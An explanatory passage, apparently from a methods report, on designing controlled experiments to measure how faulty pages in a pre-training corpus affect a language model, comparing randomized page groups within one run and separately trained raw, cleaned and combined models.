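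A developer can still make a controlled comparison with one model by planning it before training. Suppose the developer has 1,000 faulty pages, each with a different error, and a corrected version of each. The corpus could include both versions of 500 pages chosen at random and only the corrected version of the other 500. If the finished model repeats the errors from the first group more often, and the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, the faulty pages caused it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) similarly combines experiments on planted text, memorisation and invented facts in a single pre-training run.

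This comparison can measure effects that are limited to particular pages, but not a general change in tone, honesty or ability, because the same parameters produce the answers about both groups of pages. If the faulty pages made the model less accurate about everything, its answers about both groups would get worse and the comparison would underestimate the damage. A single run also can't show how much the result would vary across seeds.

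To measure the general effect of training on both corpora, the developer needs at least two more models, one trained only on the raw corpus and one only on the cleaned corpus, with the same total number of tokens as the combined model. If the combined model matches the cleaned-data model on ordinary prompts but behaves more like the raw-data model on prompts that resemble the removed text, it has learned the bad text and its behaviour depends on context. If it matches the cleaned-data model on both kinds of prompt, within a margin set in advance, both before and after further fine-tuning, the developer has good evidence that the raw text had little effect on the behaviour tested.
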